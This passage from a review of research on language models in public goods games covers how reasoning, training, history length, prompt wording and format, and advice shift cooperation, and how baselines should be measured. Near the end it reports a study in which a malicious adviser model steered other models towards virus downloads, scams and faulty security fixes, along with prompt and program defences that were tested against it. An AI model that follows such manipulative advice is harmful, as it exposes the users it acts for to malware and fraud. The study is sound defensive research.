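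DeepSeek-V3 doesn't fit the view well. It isn't a reasoning model, but it kept its points in 77% of the public goods games, so a model doesn't need a long chain of thought to free-ride. Yet it contributed 72% of its endowment in the continuous game with sanctions, so whether the same model looks like a free-rider or a cooperator can depend on the game and the prompt.

Reasoning also reduced punishment, but less consistently than it reduced cooperation. In a game where one player had taken points from another, GPT-4o paid to punish the offender in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. However, DeepSeek-R1 punished more than DeepSeek-V3 in two of the three punishment games.

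Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds of the binary public goods game. Groups of GPT-4o kept cooperating at a very high rate, while groups of o1 cooperated about 20% of the time. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less.

### Models that defect with reasoning switched off

Some recent models free-ride even when they answer directly, which complicates the view. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four one-shot games, including a binary public goods game with three players and an MPCR of 0.5. A model could give a probability for each action, and the program then drew the action at random. The older model was GPT-4o, and the five recent ones were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 (both at low reasoning effort), Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash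 with and without reasoning, counted as two models.

The recent models almost always defected, and in most cases they did so 100% of the time. The six models' average payoff across the four games was 0.07, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. GPT-4o free-rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game, but it still cooperated about half of the time in the other three.

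Switching off reasoning did not restore cooperation in Gemini 3 Flash, which suggests that reasoning at the moment of choice does not cause its free-riding. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all of their models on reasoning traces, which are chains of thought written by other models. A model might then have learned that keeping its endowment pays best, and no longer need to work this out. Reasoning would still cause the free-riding, but through training. They did not test this idea.

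The evidence that defection persists when no reasoning precedes the choice also comes from only one model, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning. The researchers had every other model write a chain of thought before it chose, including Qwen3-30B, which isn't a reasoning model.

The more serious problem is that Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, so the result is not a baseline. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's game but about 20% here, although both games are binary and have the same MPCR. Besides the instruction, the experiments differ in group size and in written reasoning, which lowered GPT-4o's contribution rate to 33% in Li and Shirado's longest chains. So the instruction may explain only a small part of the gap, and we can't tell how much from these two experiments.

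Tewolde and colleagues were mainly interested in whether selfish agents would cooperate if the rules made it worthwhile. They added four kinds of mechanism to the games:

- **Contracts.** Each model proposes payments between players that depend on what they do, and the models vote on the proposals. In the public goods game, a player gains 0.5 by keeping an endowment of 1. If a contract makes anyone who keeps it pay 0.6 to the others, contributing becomes the better choice.
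- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them under a plan that everyone knows in advance. A good plan is to contribute for everyone if all players delegate, and to keep otherwise. A player who refuses to delegate then loses the others' contributions.
- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, so they can respond to each other's earlier choices.
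- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but can see how their new partners behaved before.

On average across the four games, contracts raised payoffs 80% of the way from universal defection to universal cooperation, mediation 70% and repetition 59%. Reputation raised them only 32% of the way, or 23% when players could also see the records of their partners' earlier partners. The researchers then simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more. Payoffs under contracts, mediation and repetition rose to over 99% of the cooperative level, but without any mechanism they fell even closer to zero.

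When models explained their choices under these mechanisms, they mostly cited their own payoff. The same self-interested reasoning that led them to defect in the one-shot games led them to cooperate once cooperating raised their payoff. This agrees with the first half of the view, that models act on the payoffs they work out, but it means that reasoning reduces cooperation only where the rules reward free-riding and the model's goal is its own payoff.

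### Reasoning about a long history

Repetition can make contributing worthwhile even for a selfish player, so a model that reasons well should contribute more in a long game than in a single round. Whether it does depends heavily on how much of the past it can see. For *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open models play four games for up to 500 rounds and varied the number of earlier rounds in the prompt from 0 to 80. One was a three-player public goods game in which players apparently chose only whether to contribute, since the paper reports how often they cooperated and not how much they gave. The researchers told the models to aim for long-term rewards, gave a 99% chance of another round and asked for a chain of thought before each choice.

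Without history, six of the seven models cooperated between 0% and 11% of the time in the public goods game. With two rounds of history, the seven models' cooperation rates ranged from 44% to nearly 100%. Llama-3.3-70B changed the most, from 2.9% to 99.8%. It wrote out its reasoning in both conditions, so reasoning did not always lead it to free-ride.

Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, a pattern the researchers call the memory curse. In the public goods game, cooperation by GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, fell from 75.4% with two rounds of history to 4.0% with 80. Cooperation by the smaller GPT-OSS-20B fell from 43.5% to 5.2%. It fell by between 21 and 37 percentage points in three other models, and stayed above 97% in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

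Liu and colleagues traced the decline to the content of the history. In a separate trust game, they kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation, and cooperation largely recovered. As the history grew, the models' reasoning also contained fewer words such as "trust" and "sustain", while words such as "betray" and "risk" remained about as common. The longer history seems to have reduced the models' attention to the gains from cooperating more than it increased their suspicion.

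Removing the chain of thought generally weakened the memory curse. With 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 6.9% of the time with it. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Gemma-3-12B, reasoning lowered cooperation by 77.2 and 64.7 percentage points. These drops support the view that reasoning causes defection, but each comes from the game where reasoning lowered that model's cooperation most. Llama-3.3-70B's drop did not occur in the public goods game, where it cooperated 100% of the time even with reasoning.

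A training experiment shows that the kind of reasoning matters. The researchers trained Mistral-7B, a small model that had shown the memory curse in all four games, on chains of thought from the public goods game that looked ahead to future rounds. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rate in that game rose from 50.3% to 99.9%. It also rose in the other three games, which the training had not included. The researchers selected the chains for their style, not for the choice they led to, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the model may have partly learned to cooperate and not only to look ahead. Even so, the trained model reasoned before each choice and almost never free-rode.

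### Changes during training

A reasoning model has usually had more training than an ordinary one, so researchers need to know how training affects cooperation when the amount of reasoning stays roughly the same. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters at three stages of training: the base model, a version trained on demonstrations of good answers, and a later version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played seven games for 200 rounds and could see either the last two or the last 40 rounds. In every condition, the model wrote a short rationale before choosing.

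In the binary public goods game, with 40 rounds of history and an MPCR of 0.8, the base models contributed 59.8% of the time, the versions trained on demonstrations 43.2% and the final versions 42.2%. At an MPCR of 0.4, the figures were 57.2%, 33.7% and 31.4%. Nearly all of the drop appeared after training on demonstrations and before any training on rewards, the method most closely associated with reasoning models.

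The base models may have contributed more because they paid little attention to the payoffs, rather than because they were generous. A model that largely ignored the payoffs would contribute about half the time at any MPCR, and the base models were close to that. The trained versions contributed less but responded more to the cost of contributing. Guessing can't explain all of the base models' behaviour, though, since they cooperated about 87% of the time in a game that rewards coordination.

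Training also strengthened the memory curse. When models saw 40 rounds of history instead of two, average cooperation across the six binary games fell by 1.2 percentage points in the base models, 8.1 points after training on demonstrations and 10.9 points in the final versions. In six of the seven model families, cooperation fell more at both trained stages than in the base model. The difference between the two trained stages could be due to chance.

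This seems to conflict with Teo's finding that instruction-tuned models contribute more than base models, but that finding comes from the first round of a continuous game. Liu and colleagues also found that a single choice can be misleading. In one-shot public goods games, the final versions of models contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than the versions trained on demonstrations. This difference disappeared over 200 rounds with 40 rounds of history.

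Later training can also restore cooperation. In Nemotron-Cascade-8B, which the researchers tracked through seven training stages, a late round of instruction-following training raised cooperation in both one-shot and repeated games. A longer history still reduced the model's cooperation more than it reduced the base version's.

In another test, the researchers showed the models scripted histories and told them the current round was the last, which removes any strategic reason to contribute. Averaged over the three training stages, the models contributed 73.7% of the time, compared with 73.2% when the game was expected to continue. They only had to name an action in this test. In a separate final-round test, the two trained versions wrote a rationale first and contributed about half of the time when they saw no earlier rounds. Writing a rationale may have lowered contributions, but the tests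 also differed in their histories, payoffs and mix of training stages. These small models did not apply the dominance argument consistently, so the decline in their contributions over long games must have some other cause.

### Separating reasoning from the other causes

Comparisons that vary reasoning within one model have had mixed results. Reasoning lowered cooperation in GPT-4o and in many of the long games in *The Memory Curse*, made no clear difference in Gemini 3 Flash, and was associated with higher contributions in o3-mini. Only the o3-mini experiment used a continuous game, and its sanctions gave agents a selfish reason to contribute. None of these studies switched reasoning on and off in a plain continuous game with a prompt that set no goal.

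That experiment would be simple to run with a recent model that can answer with or without reasoning. If the model gave 12 of 20 tokens when answering directly and 3 after reasoning, the reasoning would be the likely cause. Researchers would still need to test whether the model gave less because it worked out that keeping its tokens earns the most, or because of some other effect of writing a long answer. They could tell the model, without letting it reason, that each contributed token returns only 0.4 tokens to the contributor. If this information alone brought the contribution down to 3 tokens, knowledge of the payoffs would be enough to explain the fall. They could also have the model reason at the same length about an unrelated problem before contributing, to see whether any long answer has the same effect.

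Testing the effect of the prompt requires making the same comparison under different goals. If reasoning makes a model better at pursuing its goal, it should lower contributions when the goal is to maximize the player's own payoff and raise them when the goal is to maximize the group's payoff. If it lowers contributions in both cases, reasoning pushes models towards selfishness whatever their goal.

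To isolate the effect of reasoning training, researchers would have to repeat these tests on successive versions of one model, as in *COOPSHIFT*, including versions from before and after that training. They could check the effect of model generation more easily by giving Li and Shirado's original prompt, which sets no goal, to Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched off. If it contributed nearly every time, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did, it probably defected in *CoopEval* because it was told to maximise points. If it kept its points, something must have changed between the two generations.

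## The view that the wording decides

A more sceptical view is that a language model has no fixed willingness to contribute. The prompt's description of the game determines how much the model gives, so its baseline contribution reflects the prompt as much as the model.

Some differences between experiments could be due to wording, but they could also be due to the rules. GPT-4o-mini contributed 74% of its endowment in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game with sanctions, but only about 35% in Sreedhar and colleagues' plain one-shot game, which had different rules. A proper test of the effect of wording changes only the framing.

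Few would deny that wording has some effect, but the stronger claim is that it matters more than which model is playing. If so, a ranking of models by generosity means very little. Testing this requires several models and several wordings in the same game, but most experiments vary only one of the two.

### The name of the game

Sreedhar and colleagues ran ten one-shot games with four GPT-4o-mini agents in each. Every agent had 20 dollars and the multiplier was 1.6, which makes the MPCR 0.4. In each group, a line in the agents' private biographies called the game the "Teamwork Game" for two agents and the "Taxation Game" for the other two.

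The names come from a 2014 experiment with 100 people, who gave 60% of their endowment on average in the Teamwork Game and 40% in the Taxation Game. The agents gave significantly more than people did in the Teamwork Game and significantly less in the Taxation Game. The names therefore shifted the agents' contributions in the same direction as people's, and probably by more.

Most of the gap seems to come from the word "Teamwork". Agents contributed about 35% when they contributed in private and the game had the same endowment and multiplier but no special name. The name "Taxation Game" can't have lowered contributions much below that. This comparison is rough because the 35% comes from only five games.

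Sentences that don't mention the game had a similar effect. Agents who had "read" phrases such as "we are family" and "caring for each other" contributed about 65%, while those who had "read" phrases such as "I want to profit" and "making a deal" contributed about 30%. The phrases came from an experiment with a different game, so the model was probably not repeating a published result about public goods. It may still have been imitating people more loosely, since its training data includes plenty of text in which people who talk about family also share.

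The effect of the name shrank over five rounds. Agents gave 75% in the Teamwork Game and 30% in the Taxation Game in the first round, but 55% and 45% in the fifth. Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that the effect of a name fades with time, as similar effects do among people in price-competition games. But every group included agents who saw different names, and a moderator announced the outcome after each round. The generous agents earned less than the others and had a reason to cut back. Groups in which all four agents see the same name would show whether the effect of the name itself fades.

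Agents also gave a larger share of their money when the prompt said they had more of it. In three-player games with equal endowments, they gave about 39% of 20 dollars, 48% of 50 dollars and 63% of 80 dollars. The return on each contributed dollar was the same in all three cases, and no real money was at stake. Each amount was tested in five games, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between 39% and 63% is about as large as the effect of some of the wordings.

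The same researchers tested transparency, which is easy to confuse with a change of wording but changes what the players know. Agents no longer told the moderator their contributions in a separate room, so the others could overhear. Because they contributed one after another, later agents could respond to earlier ones. Contributions averaged about 60% with transparency and 35% without it, whereas a review of 71 laboratory studies with people found an increase of only 6%. A prompt that leaves it unclear whether others will see a contribution could therefore produce very different baselines, depending on what the model assumes.

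### Stories before the game

Longer texts can shift contributions too. In *The Power of Stories*, Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-70B agents one of eight short stories about cooperation before a five-round game. Each agent received 10 tokens a round, and the multiplier was 1.5. For comparison, other agents got no story, an instruction to maximise their own reward, or one of two nonsensical stories.

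When all four agents in a group had the same story, the cooperative stories produced higher contributions than the nonsensical ones or the instruction to maximise reward. The researchers ran 100 games for each story. Stories about teamwork, including one about a turnip and one about an old man and his sons, were among the most effective.

They then repeated the games with 16 and 32 agents. Because the multiplier stayed at 1.5, the MPCR fell from 0.375 in a group of four to 0.094 in a group of 16 and 0.047 in a group of 32. In the largest groups, an agent lost more than 95% of what it contributed. The stories still ranked in roughly the same order of effectiveness, and the differences between them became clearer. This is good evidence that the text before a game can matter even when contributing is very costly to the agent.

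However, the prompt introduced each story with the words "Your behavior is influenced by the following bedtime story", so a model that contributes more after reading one may simply be following an instruction to behave like the story. Großmann and colleagues also point out that the cooperative stories were full of words about teamwork, and that they had not matched the stories for emotional tone or complexity.

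In a further 400 games, each agent received a story at random. Agents told to maximise their reward now earned the most, and agents given some of the cooperative stories earned the least. The researchers describe this as a reversal, but free-riders earn more than the other members of their group in any case. The cooperative stories may have raised contributions as before, with the benefit going to the rest of the group.

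### Playing against a supposed copy

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, varied how the prompt described the opponent. Two models played 20 rounds with 10 points a round and a multiplier of 1.6, giving an MPCR of 0.8. The prompt either called the opponent "another AI agent" or gave it the model's own name, so GPT-4o, for example, was told it would play GPT-4o. The name was false, since GPT-4o actually played Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick played Alibaba's Qwen3-235B.

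Each model also had one of three system prompts. The neutral one contained only the rules, the collective one added "Prioritize collective welfare", and the selfish one told the model to maximise its own payoff. The researchers ran 100 games for every pairing of prompts. They then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts.

The table shows by how many percentage points the contribution share changed when the prompt called the opponent a copy. Each figure is an average over the opponent's three possible prompts.

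| Model | Collective | Neutral | Selfish | Collective, reworded | Neutral, reworded | Selfish, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −21 | +9 | +21 | −6 | −4 | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −2 | +4 | +34 | −9 | −1 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7 | +3 | −4 | +4 | +1 | −3 |
| Qwen3-235B | −28 | −3 | +34 | −3 | −3 | −1 |

With the original wording, all four models except Llama 4 contributed less under the collective prompt and more under the selfish one when told they were playing with a copy of themselves.

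The increase under the selfish prompt has a sensible explanation. If two identical players are likely to make the same choice, a selfish player who contributes a point can expect the other to contribute one too, and the two points together return 1.6 points to each of them. Some of the models' explanations mentioned that both players had similar reasoning abilities. So the label may have given the models (false) information about the opponent, not merely a different description of the same game. This reasoning doesn't explain why models with the collective prompt gave less. Long and Teplica suggest these models became wary of defection.

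The effects largely disappeared with the reworded prompts. None of the average effects exceeded 9 percentage points, and for GPT-4o under the selfish prompt the effect reversed. But the researchers had also stopped asking the models for their reasoning and stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name every round. The repetition may have mattered a great deal. In one of the original games, Claude Sonnet 4 counted seven reminders and took them as a sign that the game was meant to be competitive.

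When both players had the neutral prompt, the condition closest to a baseline, the label changed contributions by about 5 points or less in both versions of the experiment. The large shifts came when at least one player had a goal, much as in the collective-risk game.

In a third experiment, four real copies of a model played together, all with the same prompt. Under the collective prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when it read its own name, and Qwen3 contributed more in the first five rounds, whereas both had previously contributed less. Under the selfish prompt, Qwen3 still gave more, while Llama 4 gave less. GPT-4o showed no significant difference. Whether models cooperate more with copies of themselves therefore depends on the goal, the wording and the size of the group.

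### The same game in two languages

Translating a prompt changes its wording but not the payoffs. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play a public goods game in English and Vietnamese. Three copies of the same model played ten rounds, and in each round each copy either contributed 10 points or kept them. The multiplier was 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9, which gives an MPCR of about 0.37, 0.67 or 0.97.

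Roughly 40% to 60% of the agents contributed at the start in both English and Vietnamese. Cooperation then fell faster in Vietnamese and ended lower. The researchers suggest that English prompts make norms of fairness more prominent, but they didn't test this. Models may instead understand the rules less well in one language, in which case the difference in cooperation may have little to do with norms. In a Prisoner's Dilemma from the same study, the researchers suspected that Claude 3.5 Haiku had misread the payoffs in Vietnamese when the amounts were very small.

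The starting rate of 40% to 60% is not a baseline either, because it may largely reflect the mix of cooperative and selfish personalities among the agents. Agents with selfish personalities contributed at most about 2% of the time.

The language affected some models more than others. Among agents with a cooperative personality, GPT-4o contributed much more often in English than in Vietnamese, whereas Mistral Large contributed about equally often in both. The averages come from only six runs for GPT-4o, eight for Claude and ten for Mistral, so the order of the models is less certain than the overall difference between the languages.

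In both languages, all three models generally cooperated more when the multiplier was higher. The payoffs therefore affected the outcome too, which is a problem for the strongest form of the view, that the wording alone decides it.

### Prose, bullet points and tables

The largest effect of presentation comes from a two-choice game, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues tested how much the details of a prompt affect cooperation in this game. They use "robustness audit" to mean a check on whether a result survives changes that shouldn't matter. They extended the work in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (October 2026), the source of most of the numbers below.

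In each game, two copies of a model played ten rounds. In a round, each earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 points and the cooperator got nothing. The prompt gave both copies the same persona, a strategic player who maximises long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. The researchers wrote this persona as a short paragraph, a bullet list or a table, and ran 30 games with each format.

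GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph and 23.0% with the bullet points. The small differences in phrasing between the two probably don't explain this gap, because the table used almost exactly the same phrases as the bullet points, and GPT-5.2 cooperated about 97% of the time with the table.

Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move. This let them check whether play between two models amplifies the effect of the format. The table gives the absolute change in cooperation, in percentage points.

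| Model | Bullet points instead of prose, fixed opponents | Same, two copies | Table instead of prose, fixed opponents | Same, two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Play between two copies amplified the effect of bullet points in three models and weakened it in DeepSeek V3.2. Amplification makes sense in a repeated game, because if bullet points make a model slightly more likely to defect in the first round, its copy may defect in return, and the two can get stuck in mutual defection. Play between copies can also hide an effect. In the May paper, the persona in table form earned 2 points a round more than the persona in prose against an opponent that always cooperated, which is the full difference between always defecting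 and always cooperating. Yet two copies of GPT-5.2 with the table persona almost always cooperated with each other, perhaps because neither gave the other a pattern to exploit.

Moral wording had a smaller effect. When the prompt described the choice as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person, cooperation between two copies of GPT-5.2 rose by 19.3 percentage points. It rose by 2.2 points in DeepSeek V3.2 and did not change significantly in the other two models. Describing cooperation as safer but vulnerable changed cooperation by less than 8 points in every model. The format of the memory had the smallest effect. Showing the earlier rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics, changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6.2 points and did not significantly change it in the other models.

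Moral wording raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points, so the model must have cooperated at most 80.7% of the time with the standard wording. That test used the prose persona, but the same persona produced 98.2% cooperation in the test of formats. Either some other part of the prompt differed between the two tests, or the rate varies considerably from one batch of games to the next. Both are reasons not to rely on a single figure.

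These results come from a binary game, so we can't infer from them how much bullet points would change a continuous contribution. The persona also gave the models a selfish goal, so none of the rates is a baseline.

### Whether the wording outweighs the model

The most direct support for the bolder claim comes from *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), a study of pre-filled contributions in two social dilemmas. The prompt included a line with a default choice, much as an online form might suggest a donation. The models' choices moved towards the default, and the wording of that line affected the size of the shift more than the choice of model did. The shift was smaller when the line was phrased as permission and larger when it was phrased as an instruction. However, a default suggests what to do, so the line is closer to a recommendation than to a neutral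 description of the game.

People respond to wording too. The 100 participants in the 2014 experiment gave very different amounts under the two names, in line with Zelmer's result on framing. Most economists would still say that people have a tendency to cooperate, but that their willingness to contribute depends on how they understand the situation. The same could be true of models. If so, a model's tendency to cooperate is its whole pattern of responses to different prompts, and one model can be more generous than another across most prompts.

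Some differences between models do survive a change of wording. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote the prompt for their game with sanctions as a story about members investing in a community project. Llama-3.3-70B still contributed 94% of its endowment, and o1-mini contributed somewhat more than before but remained much less cooperative. The researchers conclude that the models' strategic calculations matter more than the phrasing. That is fair for the comparison between these two models, which were already very far apart. But the share of free-riders among the o1-mini agents fell from 69.3% to 45.7%, a sizeable change given that the rules stayed the same. Teo's results also suggest that wording is not decisive, since it affected first-round contributions less than instruction tuning did.

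Giving two models the same prompt doesn't settle the matter, though, because the difference between them can depend on which prompt the researcher chooses. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, replacing prose with bullet points lowered cooperation by 75.2 points in GPT-5.2 and by 1.3 points in DeepSeek V3.2, so the difference between the two models shifted by about 74 points. If one researcher used only prose and another used only bullet points, both could report precise comparisons and still reach very different results.

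Wording thus matters more than the model in only some experiments. There is clear evidence that the name of the game affects how GPT-4o-mini plays an ordinary continuous game with no stated goal, but nobody has compared a wide range of names and descriptions across many current models. Until someone does, a model's baseline from a single prompt is best read as one observation of how that model plays.

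### What a baseline must report

A baseline should therefore come from several wordings of the same rules, with repeated runs of each. Repeating one prompt many times is not a substitute. Suppose that a model's average contribution share varies between reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of $\sigma_w$, and that it varies between runs of the same wording with a standard deviation of $\sigma_r$. If a researcher picks $W$ wordings at random and runs each of them $R$ times, the standard error of the overall average is

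$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{WR}}$$

More runs of the same wording reduce only the error from variation between runs. If the standard deviation is 20 percentage points both between wordings and between runs of the same wording, 100 runs of one wording give a standard error of about 20 points. Splitting the 100 runs evenly across ten wordings reduces it to about 6.6 points. Results from a single wording will look much more precise than they are, because the spread of the runs doesn't include the variation between wordings.

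The average should also come with a measure of spread, because models that behave very differently can have the same average. For example, one model might give 10 of 20 tokens under every wording, while another gives 20 in the Teamwork Game and none in the Taxation Game. Studies should report the spread between wordings separately from the spread between runs, since the first measures sensitivity to the prompt and the second measures randomness. For a continuous game, the distribution of contributions is useful too.

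Ye and colleagues recommend that researchers state which features of the prompt they varied, which results held up and which features they left untested. They point out that other fields have developed routine checks for this kind of sensitivity, in answer to the objection that every empirical method has it. If testing everything would cost too much, they suggest starting with the features most likely to affect the particular claim. For claims about contributions, the evidence suggests starting with the name of the game, any sentence that implies a goal, the description of the other players and the format of any persona. Testing how the prompt displays earlier rounds seems less urgent, at least in the models that Ye and colleagues studied.

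The same applies to experiments on explicit advice about how to play. A researcher who adds advice to only one wording of the prompt learns how the advice works in that wording. Testing each wording with and without the advice would also show whether the effect of the advice depends on how the prompt describes the game.

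## Whether advice changes what models contribute

No known study directly tests whether advice changes what models contribute in public goods games, though a recent one may exist. Such a study would have the same models play a continuous game under three conditions: no advice, advice to contribute, and advice to keep their tokens. Ideally, they would also play a binary game with the same MPCR. The available evidence is indirect and comes from studies of models receiving advice in other tasks and of people receiving advice in public goods games.

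A few experiments with models come close to testing advice. In the study of pre-filled contributions, models moved towards the suggested choice, but a default comes without an adviser or an argument. Huynh and colleagues told models in the collective-risk game that only their own payoff mattered, which sets a goal the model isn't free to ignore. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, found that public messages between players raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's average contribution from 10 to 20 tokens, the maximum. But a promise from another player is evidence of what that player will do, so its effect can't be attributed to advice. Neither can the effect of the managers in that experiment, who could punish low contributors and so changed the payoffs.

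*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that extra information in the prompt can influence models fairly easily in economic games. That conclusion rests on exploratory studies of two-player games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some of the extra information was framing rather than advice, such as a prompt that called the opponent a casual friend.

### Comparing a rise with a fall

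Suppose a model contributes 70% of its endowment at baseline, 85% after cooperative advice and 35% after competitive advice. Competitive advice lowers its contribution by 35 percentage points, while cooperative advice raises it by only 15. But the contribution can fall by at most 70 points and rise by at most 30, so each piece of advice produces half of the largest possible change in its direction.

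If $b$ is the contribution share at baseline, $a_+$ the share after cooperative advice and $a_-$ the share after competitive advice, the fractions of the room used are

$$U = \frac{a_+ - b}{1 - b} \qquad \text{and} \qquad D = \frac{b - a_-}{b}$$

In the example, $U = 0.15/0.30$ and $D = 0.35/0.70$, so both are 0.5.

Real models differ widely in how much advice could change their contributions. In Seyedin and colleagues' game, five copies of a model each received 20 tokens a round, and the MPCR was 0.32. The table shows what the copies contributed without messages or a manager, and how far advice could have moved those contributions.

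| Model | Mean contribution (of 20) | Contribution share | Largest possible rise | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0 | 60% | 40 points | 60 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 | 50% | 50 points | 50 points |
| GPT-4o | 9.95 | 50% | 50 points | 50 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.44 | 42% | 58 points | 42 points |
| Grok 3 | 1.52 | 8% | 92 points | 8 points |
| Qwen Plus | 0.00 | 0% | 100 points | 0 points |

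If susceptibility were measured in raw points, Grok 3 could never appear very susceptible to competitive advice, and Qwen Plus would appear immune to it. Both could still appear very susceptible to cooperative advice.

The room measure becomes unreliable when a model has little room left. If a model's baseline is 95%, a rise of 2.5 points uses half of its room, but that is only half a token out of 20 and could easily be chance. At a baseline of 0% or 100%, one of the two fractions is undefined.

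Another reasonable measure, often used for binary games, is the change in the odds of cooperating. A rise from 70% to 85% multiplies the odds by about 2.4, while a fall from 70% to 35% divides them by about 4.3, so by this measure the competitive advice in the example was stronger. All three measures treat rises and falls alike when the baseline is 50%, so researchers comparing the two kinds of advice should look for a game with a baseline near that. Changing the MPCR might produce such a baseline, though some models hardly respond to it.

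The group's earnings depend on the raw shift in contributions. In a game with four players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, the group gains 7.2 tokens if every player contributes 15 percentage points more of their endowment, and loses 16.8 if every player contributes 35 points less. A model can therefore be equally open to good and bad advice, yet bad advice can lower the group's earnings more than good advice raises them.

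When advice names an amount, psychologists often calculate the weight of advice, which is the change in the player's contribution divided by the change the adviser asked for. If a model would have given 10 tokens, is advised to give 18, and gives 14, it has moved 4 tokens out of 8, a weight of 0.5. Dividing by the requested change lets researchers compare responses to modest and extreme requests.

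None of these measures helps if the baseline is unstable. Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed something in 96% of its decisions in the baseline games above, but in only 55.5% when Seyedin and colleagues repeated what appears to be the same condition for their experiment on messages. If one batch had included advice, the difference of about 40 points would have looked like a strong effect of that advice. Researchers should therefore run the baseline games alongside the advised ones rather than reuse results from an earlier batch.

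### Helpful and malicious advisers

Recent models follow advice readily in tasks that have a right answer. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on three kinds of task. The models had to find a safe download among websites, some of which spread viruses, choose the best deal among online listings that included a scam, and identify which of four code changes fixed a security flaw.

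An older model, GPT-5, acted as the adviser. It had the right answer and sent a message at every decision, which the prompt described as a suggestion from an external adviser. A helpful adviser recommended the best action, while a malicious one steered the model away from that action or towards the worst action. The models weren't told which adviser they had.

Without advice, the models solved about 71% of the tasks on average. Helpful advice raised this by 19.9 percentage points, to 91%, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6 points, to about 31%. The drop was about twice the gain, but the success rate also had more room to fall than to rise. Helpful advice produced about 69% of the largest possible gain and malicious advice about 57% of the largest possible drop, so the results don't show that models follow bad advice more readily than good.

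Robinson and colleagues measured how often the models solved the task, so their results don't show exactly how often models followed the malicious adviser. A model that failed after bad advice may have followed it or made its own mistake. The effect also varied a lot between tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's solve rate fell by 75 points on web tasks but by only 10 on coding tasks. The larger figure is uncertain because there were only four web tasks.

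The models had some ability to recognise bad advice. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate recommended actions from −1 (works against the goal) to 1 (the best way to reach it), malicious recommendations averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. They conclude that the models trust advisers too much to check their advice, and suggest that training on human feedback may be the cause, since it rewards models for satisfying users. They did not test this explanation. The collective-risk game showed a similar gap between what models can work out and what they do, as several models correctly compared the payoffs but didn't act on the comparison.

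The researchers added a warning to the system prompt that the recommendation "can either be helpful or manipulative" and that the model should follow it only if it seemed correct. This raised the solve rate under malicious advice by 18.1 points on average, less than half of the drop the advice had caused, and by only 0.8 points in the coding task. The warning also lowered the solve rate under helpful advice by 15.6 points. If half of all advisers were helpful and half malicious, it would raise the overall solve rate by little more than one point. The warning seems to have made the models less likely to follow advice in general, without making them much better at telling good advice from bad.

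Robinson and colleagues did better with a program that separates the adviser's words from the decision. In three separate requests, the program has the model extract the recommended action, rate that action without seeing the adviser's message, and choose an action without advice. It uses the rating to update a trust score between 0 and 1, then compares that score with an estimate of how well the model does on its own. If the two actions differ, the program follows the advice when the trust score is higher and the model's own choice when the estimate is higher. This raised the solve rate under malicious advice by 36.4 points but lowered it under helpful advice by 17.2.

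The loss occurs because the program is cautious. If trust starts at 0.5 and the model gives the first recommendation a positive rating $v$, the researchers' settings raise the trust score to $0.5 + 0.25v^2$. For a model that solves 70% of tasks on its own, the program follows the adviser only if the score exceeds 0.7, which requires a rating of about 0.9 or higher. In tasks with a single decision, most of the helpful advice would therefore have no effect.

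### Suggestions and defaults

Older models also followed suggestions more often than people did. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o3-mini, in a game that other researchers had designed for people. The player picks one of several baskets of prizes and can pay to learn how many prizes of each kind a basket holds. A nudge steers a choice by changing how the options appear, without ruling any out.

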